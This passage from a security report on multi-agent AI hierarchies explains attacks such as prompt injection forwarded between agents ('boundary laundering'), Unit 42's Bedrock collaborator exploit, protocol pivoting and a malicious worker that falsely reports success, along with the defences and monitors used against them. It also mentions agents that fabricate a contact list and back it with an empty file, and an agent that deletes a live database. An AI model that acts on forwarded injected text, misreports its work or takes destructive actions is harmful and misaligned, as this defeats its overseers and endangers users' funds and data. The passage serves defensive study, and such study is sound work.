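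Dividing the power to issue permissions reduces that risk. *InterSAGE* (2026) warns that in two other delegation designs, an attacker who captures the component that issues credentials can create one with full authority. In its own design, the developer signs the outer limits of an agent's permissions, and the company that runs the agent can grant permissions only within them. The purchasing company could adapt this by having its finance department sign a limit of $10,000 per payment, to confirmed accounts only. If the bank connection checked both signatures, an attacker who captured the everyday policy engine could still issue false permissions, but only within those limits. The finance department would need its key only to change the limits, so it could keep the key offline.

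## Checking instructions and reports between levels

Limits on authority don't stop false reports, or permitted instructions that serve an attacker. Catching these requires checking the message itself. A check can answer four questions, and a message that passes on one may fail on another. The table applies these questions to an instruction from the coordinator to pay Birch $4,200.

| Question | What "yes" means here | What can answer it |
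|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | It came from the coordinator, and nobody altered it | A digital signature |
| May the sender ask for it? | The coordinator's permissions cover this payment | A monitor with stored permissions |
| Does it fit the user's task? | The company wants its March invoices paid, and this is one of them | A comparison with the original task |
| Is it true? | Birch delivered what it billed for | A record that neither Birch nor the coordinator controls |

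A signature proves only that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact message. An attacker who captures the coordinator can use its key, so the fraudulent instructions carry valid signatures. An honest agent can also sign a false statement, as when the invoice reader correctly copies a false date from a delivery note. Signatures are still useful because they add almost no overhead and a monitor needs to know who sent a message to look up the sender's permissions.

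An agent can have permission to send a message whose content doesn't fit the task, as DelegateGuard's leaks in code review showed. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes software that checks every message against its sender, its recipient, the task and the labels on the data. Somebody has to write the rules for these checks. The task description has to come from the user, because a compromised coordinator could write one to fit its own instructions.

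The main thing to check about a report going up the hierarchy is whether it is true. When the supervisor swapped Alder's and Birch's delivery records, its report was false, even though it really came from the supervisor, the supervisor was allowed to send it, and it was what the management agent had asked for.

### Two lieutenants and a traitor

A classic result shows what signatures can and can't do. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied faulty computers that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. They presented the problem as a story about an army. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal ones need a procedure that meets two conditions:

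1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With two lieutenants and unsigned messages, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, so he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. But in that case Lieutenant 2 is loyal, and by the same reasoning he must obey the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

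Withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger armies to the case of three. If 3m generals could withstand m traitors, three generals could withstand one by each playing the parts of m generals, since the traitor would control only m parts. But three generals can't withstand a traitor. The networks of Zheng and colleagues seemed to beat this classical limit, with members that were weak rather than dishonest. The problem is no easier if the generals need to agree only approximately, for example to attack within ten minutes of each other.

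If one of four generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can still agree on an order. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received from the commander, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true copies each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three orders and so make the same decision. This takes nine messages. With seven generals and two traitors, the method needs another round of relaying and 156 messages.

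Signatures let loyal lieutenants agree no matter how many traitors there are. A lying lieutenant can't forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat. If the lieutenants exchange their signed orders and the orders conflict, they know the commander is a traitor and can all fall back on the same default.

An order can meet both conditions and still be disastrous, because a traitorous commander can send the same bad order to everyone with a valid signature. To get a reasonable plan, Lamport and colleagues have every general observe the enemy and share an opinion, then decide by majority vote. The agreement procedure ensures that all loyal generals count the same votes. In the purchasing company, only one agent reads each invoice, so a majority vote isn't possible.

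A coordinator might tell the payment agent to pay Birch but tell the supervisor that it ordered a payment to Alder. Signed instructions would expose this if the payment agent forwards the instruction it received. They would not expose the theft through a changed bank account, because the two instructions in that theft go to different workers and don't contradict each other.

### Planning before reading the data

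One way to make instructions fit the user's task is to write the whole plan before any agent reads outside material. CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents, does this with two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not what the tools return, and writes a short program containing every possible tool call. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted material. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and can block a call if a policy forbids using a value in it.

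For an invoice, the program might extract the amount, pay it if it is within the budget, and otherwise refer it to a person. The invoice's text can change the amount, and so whether the program pays it or refers it, but it can't add a step that changes a bank account, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent instructs another, a failure they call boundary laundering. They built a coordinator, a database worker and a messaging worker, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had planted text in the database with a request to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database worker kept to their plans, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its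 instruction to the messaging worker. That worker treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model treated the planted text as a trusted request and added an email to the attacker.

They also prove that the gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result on. It shows that untrusted data can set an agent's plan in at least one task, but not that such tasks are common.

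The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits what a coordinator sends into two channels, one for the instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and one for the content, which the worker's planning model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also passes on a record of where each value came from, so that a policy such as "never pay an account number taken from an invoice" could apply across the hierarchy.

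The researchers tested this on the AgentDojo tasks, with the tools divided among two to four workers under a coordinator. The table gives the attack success rate in 949 runs for each model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
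| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks. About nine got through in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering, so the measured benefit of the second channel is small. The demonstration with the job applicants and the proof are better reasons to use the second channel, because an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

The main drawback is lost flexibility. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from fixing the plan too early, since some tasks need a step that becomes apparent only after a tool returns its result. Developers also have the modest, one-time job of describing the format of every tool's output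 in advance, so that the planning model can write code for data it will never receive.

CaMeL does not check whether data is true. In several runs, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The coordinator's program, written beforehand, used that data anyway. A false amount on an invoice would also lead to a wrong payment if it stayed within the budget. The current interpreter also misses some indirect influences, where an untrusted value determines a supposedly trusted one.

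*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a related control that needs no fixed plan. Agents handle only placeholders, such as "Alder's account number", and trusted software fills in each real value after checking that the agent may use it. A payment agent can't leak account numbers this way, because it never receives them.

### Changing the plan without taking orders from workers

Many tasks can't follow a fixed plan, so other defences let the plan change but limit how workers can influence it. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives a grammar and a set of rules from the task before work begins. The grammar specifies which agents may run and in what order. The rules, which a language model writes, govern what the coordinator may tell each agent. If an instruction violates the grammar or the rules, the coordinator can try another agent if the original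 grammar allows it.

Kaer, the system by Mallick and colleagues, starts with a minimal plan and repairs it when a subtask fails. The failed worker chooses from a fixed list of reasons, such as "input artifact absent" or "endpoint access denied", and none of its own text reaches the planning model. That model can make only seven kinds of change, including repeating a subtask, giving it to another worker and adding a new one, and it can't alter completed work. Software then checks that the new plan uses only capabilities the user has approved for the task and that it sends each worker's output only to permitted recipients.

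Mallick and colleagues compared the two designs with the undefended Magentic-One on their 14 tasks that require replanning, using a malicious file reader in the attack runs. They also tested a version of Kaer in which workers explained failures in their own words, and a version of ControlValve without its rules. Each cell gives the share of attacks blocked, followed by the share of tasks completed when no agent was malicious.

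| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3%, 64.3% | 88.0%, 65.7% | 79.9%, 41.4% |
| Kaer with free text | 75.7%, 74.3% | 76.3%, 60.0% | 72.3%, 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 34.3% | 78.7%, 54.3% |
| ControlValve without rules | 42.2%, 75.7% | 59.1%, 68.6% | 60.2%, 55.7% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0%, 91.4% | 47.8%, 78.6% | 50.1%, 84.3% |

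The fixed list blocked more attacks than free text with all three models, but Kaer's task completion rate was 13 to 43 percentage points lower than Magentic-One's. Kaer solved the same eight of the 14 tasks with both Sol and Terra. Most of the other six depended on something a worker had discovered, such as where a figure was stored, which no item on the list could express. A longer list might allow Kaer to solve some of these tasks, but it would also give a malicious worker more ways to influence the plan.

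The comparison probably favors Kaer somewhat, because Kaer's designers built the benchmark around replanning, and ControlValve is weakest on tasks that need an agent nobody foresaw. The two designs also stop different attacks. With Sol, attempts to end a task early succeeded 59% of the time against ControlValve and never against Kaer, because ControlValve checks the instructions a coordinator sends but not the ones it omits. Attempts to lock a database succeeded 5% of the time against ControlValve and 20% against Kaer.

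Kaer did worst against a worker that did nothing and reported success. This attack worked 34% of the time with Sol, but never against Magentic-One, whose coordinator read the worker's replies and noticed the missing work. Hiding workers' text from the planning model kept out false instructions but made false reports harder to detect.

Mallick and colleagues largely fixed this by having a model judge whether each output met the subtask's instruction. This check is similar to the sceptical verifier in Wang and Mannby's test. When the malicious worker always reported success, the share of attacks blocked rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models, and these models completed about as many tasks as before. With DeepSeek, completed runs rose from 29 to 38 of 70, because the check also caught unintentional mistakes. The check adds one model call per successful subtask.

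The judging model reads the worker's text, so an attacker might fool it. But it can only accept the output or choose a reason from the same fixed list, so fooling it gains the attacker no more than having the worker itself report success or failure. The judge can also check the output only against what it can see, so it would miss a plausible false amount from the invoice reader unless it had the invoice.

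CaMeL, ControlValve and Kaer are designed to protect an uncompromised coordinator from its workers. If an attacker has rewritten the coordinator's standing instructions, the planning model may write the attacker's plan from the start. Kaer would still limit that plan to the capabilities the user had approved, but if the task required both changing the account and making a payment, those capabilities would let the attacker steal the payment.

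### Combining answers from several workers

When the coordinator can't tell whether a worker's answer is true, it can give the same subtask to several workers and compare. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a rule for choosing among m answers when at most f of the workers are malicious. Software first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the answers differ in meaning. Each answer k then gets the score

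S(k) = Σ cos(eₖ, eₗ)

where eₖ is the embedding of answer k and the sum covers only the m − f − 2 other answers most similar to it. The coordinator uses the answer with the highest score. With ten workers and f = 2, each answer needs six close neighbours to score well, and two colluding workers can supply each other with only one.

The guarantee rests on an assumption that honest answers are usually close to the right one. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the right answer. The chosen answer, even if it comes from a malicious worker, then has a similarity of more than

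1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

This holds with probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ measures how widely honest answers scatter. For ten workers with f = 2, C² is about 10. If honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.98, the guarantee is only about 0.80. With f = 4, C² is 25 and the guarantee drops to 0.50.

The formula requires m to be at least 2f + 2, so a clear majority of honest workers is enough, whereas more than two-thirds of the generals had to be loyal. The requirement is lower here because one trusted coordinator receives all the answers, so a malicious worker can't tell different recipients different things. The rule gives no protection if the coordinator is compromised.

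Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Ten workers answered each subtask, using models chosen at random from six. Two workers in one group were malicious. Their attack refined the false answers in up to 15 rounds against a copy of the system.

When a model summarised the ten answers, the attack made 61% of final answers wrong on news tasks, even though the attacker did not know the honest answers, the coordinator's model or the rule for combining answers. Against some other rules, better-informed attackers succeeded every time. Against the new rule, no attack succeeded in more than 2% of tasks, and the rule did not measurably reduce quality when there was no attack. When a group's only worker was malicious, the attack always succeeded.

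The rule failed when f was set to 1 but two workers were malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend setting f to m/2 − 1, which is four for ten workers. This setting barely affected quality in their tests.

However, the false answers in these tests were very different from the true ones. Without an attack, the system's final answers had an average similarity of about 0.3 to the answers the attacker wanted. Invoice totals of $4,200 and $42,000 would probably have much closer embeddings, as would two account numbers that differ by one digit. For fields like these, software should compare the values exactly and take the majority value.

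Copies of one model can defeat the rule, although Wang and colleagues did not test this case. Suppose each of ten invoice readers has a 5% chance of being misled by a particular document. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more are misled is about one in 16,000. If they are identical copies that all react the same way, the chance is 5%, the same as for one reader. The misled readers would also agree closely, so the rule would give their false answer a high score. The guarantee would not apply, because the "honest" workers would no longer be likely to be right.

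Using different models helps, and in the tests attacks succeeded less often as the number of models in the pool rose from two to eight. But ten different models that read the same backdated delivery note will all report the same false date.

Ten readers also cost about ten times as much as one. For invoices, three readers on different models, with their readings compared for an exact match, would tolerate one false reading at three times the cost. This works only for subtasks that are safe to repeat, such as reading an invoice. If three agents each paid the invoice, the supplier would be paid three times.

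### A second approval before irreversible actions

A dangerous action needs a second approval before it is carried out because, as the TrustFork tests showed, the harm is rarely undone afterward. A bank transfer, for example, often can't be recovered, while a bad budget can be corrected the next quarter.

Kaer requires the user's approval when a repair needs a capability that the user did not include at the start. The approval covers one capability for one subtask and one worker, so it does not transfer if the coordinator gives the subtask to another worker. If the user refuses, the planning model can't propose the same repair again for that failure.

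The information an approver sees matters as much as who the approver is. A clerk who reads only the coordinator's summary is in the same position as the management agent and will approve a false request if it is well written. To approve a payment to a new bank account, the clerk needs the exact account and amount, the date the account last changed, and independent contact details for the supplier. The clerk can then judge whether the payment fits the task and whether the claim behind it is true. A second agent could do part of this more cheaply, but it should run on a different model and read the records itself.

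Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on how likely fraud is. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if it goes through, d the share of frauds the approver catches and c the cost of one approval. Approval pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

If a check takes a clerk ten minutes, costs $8 and catches 80% of frauds, it is worth doing on a $4,200 payment when more than about one in 420 such payments is fraudulent. For a $100 payment, the fraud rate would have to be above one in ten. The rate for routine payments to long-standing accounts is probably well below both thresholds, but the rate for first payments to a changed account may well exceed one in 420.

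Checking only payments to new or changed accounts also takes much less time. If the company makes 1,000 payments a month and 20 go to such accounts, checking all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, while checking the 20 would take just over three. A clerk who has to approve every payment may also start approving without looking, which lowers d. If the company instead checks only payments above a certain size, that threshold, like the payment limits, should apply to a running total.

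Delay matters more in some hierarchies than in others. An invoice due in 30 days can wait overnight for a clerk, but making an agent wait that long to repair a failed server would prolong the outage. The agent's operators might therefore let it restart programs freely and require approval only for installing new software.

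## What deployed frameworks enforce and what official guidance asks for

Companies usually build agent hierarchies with ready-made frameworks, so a hierarchy's security depends on which checks the framework runs by default and which ones the company's developers remember to add.

### What the frameworks check by default

*Delegation Without Trust* derives eight requirements from its demanding standard, under which an attacker may control everything a model writes. It applies them to three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. It also rates nine existing security standards, including OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit and MCP's own authorization rules. The last column below shows the best rating any of the nine received. Where the paper rates MCP inconsistently, the cell gives both ratings.

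| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP | Best of nine standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person | No | Partly | Yes |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No | Yes |
| A stolen credential is useless to the thief | No | Partly | Yes |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly or no | Yes |
| Revocation promptly reaches every checkpoint | No | Partly or no | Partly |
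| A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain | No | Partly or no | Partly |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly | Yes |

The columns rest on different kinds of evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote the paper, ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model. This shows whether the software would stop a forbidden call, but not how often a model would make one. They only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and they judged MCP and the other standards from their specifications. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills these gaps. But the main finding is easy to believe, since none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system and developers who want permission checks have to add them.

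Combining the nine standards would still leave gaps, because none of them fully provides revocation or a tamper-evident log. The standards that meet the other requirements also don't work together on their own. The paper found no standard way to issue, at each delegation, a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the last, is tied to its holder and is checked outside the model. Niyikiza's proposal comes close but is still a draft.

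Dantuluri and Sundi therefore wrote their own checkpoint, in about 160 lines of Python. It withstood 11 direct attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a captured worker could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one unrestricted credential. The 8,100 figure is true by definition, because an unrestricted credential permits every action. They simulated only captured workers, so they have no figure for a captured coordinator. They have not yet installed the checkpoint in any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

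A specification's rules only protect systems whose operators implement them. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. The survey team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Amazon Bedrock's supervisor mode

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a commercial service for building groups of agents. In its supervisor mode, a coordinator (the "supervisor") messages its workers ("collaborators") through a built-in tool. A second mode adds a router that sends simple requests directly to one collaborator and complex ones to the supervisor.

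In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a sample application in their own accounts. The application had a supervisor and three collaborators that gave advice on energy use. Acting as ordinary users of its chatbot, the researchers first got the supervisor to describe its collaborators, then to forward a message unchanged to the one they chose. The collaborator acted on the message as a task from its supervisor.

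Under attack, one collaborator paraphrased its own instructions, and another described its tools. In a third, more serious attack, a collaborator opened a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker. The developers had intended the ticket tool only for solar panel faults that the system could not resolve. The supervisor's prompt also told it not to reveal its tools or agents. Both limits failed because no software enforced them.

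Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Two existing settings block the attacks: a guardrail that looks for prompt attacks and a pre-processing step that classifies each request before the agents see it. The researchers left both off during the tests. When they turned on the guardrail, it stopped every attack they had shown.

This is a good reason to use the guardrail, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knew about it. Both settings judge text, and the false fault reports in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments got past most such filters. Unit 42 also recommends strict checks inside the tools. A ticket tool that accepted only a panel's serial number and a fault code would have no field for a refund request, whichever agent sent it.

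AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives similar advice in *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, which describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, agents share a network with no internal boundaries, and receivers don't verify who sent a message. Level three adds signed messages between zones, and level four adds policies that enforce trust boundaries at the tools. A company at level three would therefore have signatures but no such policy to stop a captured coordinator. AWS also warns that companies often let any user or program in an account start, stop or change any workflow, which would let an attacker control the work without deceiving an agent.

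### Demonstrations and real losses

In October 2026, the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin disclosed attacks in which a planted instruction enters one component and is passed on as an ordinary request from a trusted agent. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two software flaws from the disclosure. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, could make the server contact addresses inside a company's network. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a data-export tool from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7.

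The attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach abilities that only another protocol offers, a technique Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting. The May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* describes three scenarios involving MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for delegation between agents. It argues that the designers of each protocol planned its security as if it ran alone. Fixing the two flaws would not remove this problem, because the receiving agent would still check a request from a fellow agent less strictly than one from an outsider. Antipov mentions no victims.

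Other reports from 2026 describe attacks on the platforms that host agents. Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, reported that a single malicious prompt could let an attacker steal credentials and compromise other agents in the same account and region. AgentCore is a separate service from Bedrock Agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported a similar result on Google's AI platform, where one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project. If the purchasing company ran all six agents in one such account or project, an attacker might not need the coordinator to compromise the others.

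The certification company PECB describes an attack closer to the purchasing company's problem. Over several exchanges that the user never sees, a malicious agent gets a financial assistant to buy shares without the user's approval. This too is a scenario, not a report of stolen money.

The best-documented real loss happened without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the incident, which took place in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four agents each lost more than eight hours searching for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

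Other known losses fit the pattern less well. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported led to real break-ins, but the attackers had built the agent hierarchy themselves. A Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database, but it was working alone. The shortage of clear cases is weak evidence of how often they happen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that public databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they catch internally.

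### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The purchasing company, whose agents can send any sum to any supplier, would go against both recommendations.

The agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. In one scenario, a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access to its customer support system. An attacker compromises the component, and the support agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. Because little separates the agents, the attacker then moves to those handling billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central point that approves or denies every request while the system runs, and credentials issued only when a privileged action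 needs them.

The agencies' main structural worry is that faults spread between closely connected agents. In another scenario, a small planning flaw causes agents to pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool whose instructions compromise another agent. The agencies suggest separate roles for orchestrating, reading and acting. They also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. In the purchasing company, approval by several agents would add little protection if all of them obeyed the coordinator.

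The guidance also warns that when agents create or instruct other agents, operators may not see the new agents or long chains of delegation. It says that no agent should change its own privileges, and that organisations should prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, the delegation rule allows unapproved delegation that has a timer and a record. It doesn't require the new agent to have less authority than its creator, although an appendix recommends fitting permissions to each subtask.

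### The Gradient Institute report

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The report gives a selection of controls for each kind of failure and lets organisations choose among them. It also states that publication does not commit the government to any course of action.

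The report sorts systems by who governs them. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations follow shared rules, and in the third, agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet under no common authority. The purchasing company seems to belong to the first group, but if Birch used an agent to write its invoices and answer questions about them, the system would include an agent that the company could not inspect or shut down. A payment to Birch would also leave the company, which could not reverse it without outside help.

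When the institute consulted industry in mid-2026, it found that companies rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. The main exceptions were coding tools that create workers for subtasks. Customer-facing systems mostly used a single handoff from a router to a specialist. This limited coordination may be another reason why clear incidents are scarce.

The report recommends narrowing delegated authority at each step and checking it again at every privileged action. Each agent should also verify that the person it works for sanctioned the request. The central decision point in the Five Eyes guidance is safer because it doesn't depend on the worker model's judgement.

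### Recommendations that limit and recommendations that record

The table sorts the most relevant recommendations from the two documents by what would happen if an attacker took over the coordinator, which the documents themselves don't do.

| Recommendation | Where it appears | Effect on a captured coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Central check of every request | Australian Signals Directorate | Limits it to what the stored permissions allow |
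| Human approval of high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Stops those actions unless it deceives the approver |
| Narrower authority at each delegation | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Limits its workers but leaves its own authority intact |
| Time limits and caps on new agents | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Limits how many it can create and how long they run |
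| Coordinator passes on a shutdown signal | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | None if it withholds the signal |
| Signed commands | Australian Signals Directorate | Only identifies it as the sender |
| Logs of actions and handoffs | Both | Only records what it did |

Human approval works only if the coordinator can't decide when to ask for it, so the Five Eyes agencies leave that decision to the system's designers or operators. The approvers also have to stay alert. Gradient Institute suggests testing this by adding known bad cases to their queue and counting how many they catch. The purchasing company could use the result to estimate the share of frauds its clerks would catch.

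Logs can limit damage if someone acts on them in time. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying agents write access to the logs, so that a compromised coordinator can't erase the record of its instructions. They also recommend having independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs. That comparison would expose the supervisor that swapped Alder's and Birch's delivery figures, but not Birch's backdated delivery notes.

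### A comparison of 16 guidance frameworks

Companies can consult many other guidance documents, which are also called frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to NIST's request for information, scored 16 of them against 193 threats. Guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. Coverage across all 16 was weakest for unpredictable agent behaviour and data leaks.

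The list of threats is an unreliable basis for exact scores. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates from a long description of multi-agent systems, and one certified professional did the first review. A model can split one danger into many entries and miss another, and both errors would change the percentages. Some of the threats are still plausible and useful to know about. For example, an approval screen may show one agent's stated purpose while hiding that a second agent will make a payment.

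The scores are also easy to misread, because each percentage is probably an average score on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3. OWASP's 65.3% overall would then be an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the paper treats as an acceptable minimum. This would explain how the paper can state that no framework covers a majority of any category. It would also mean that a document that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%.
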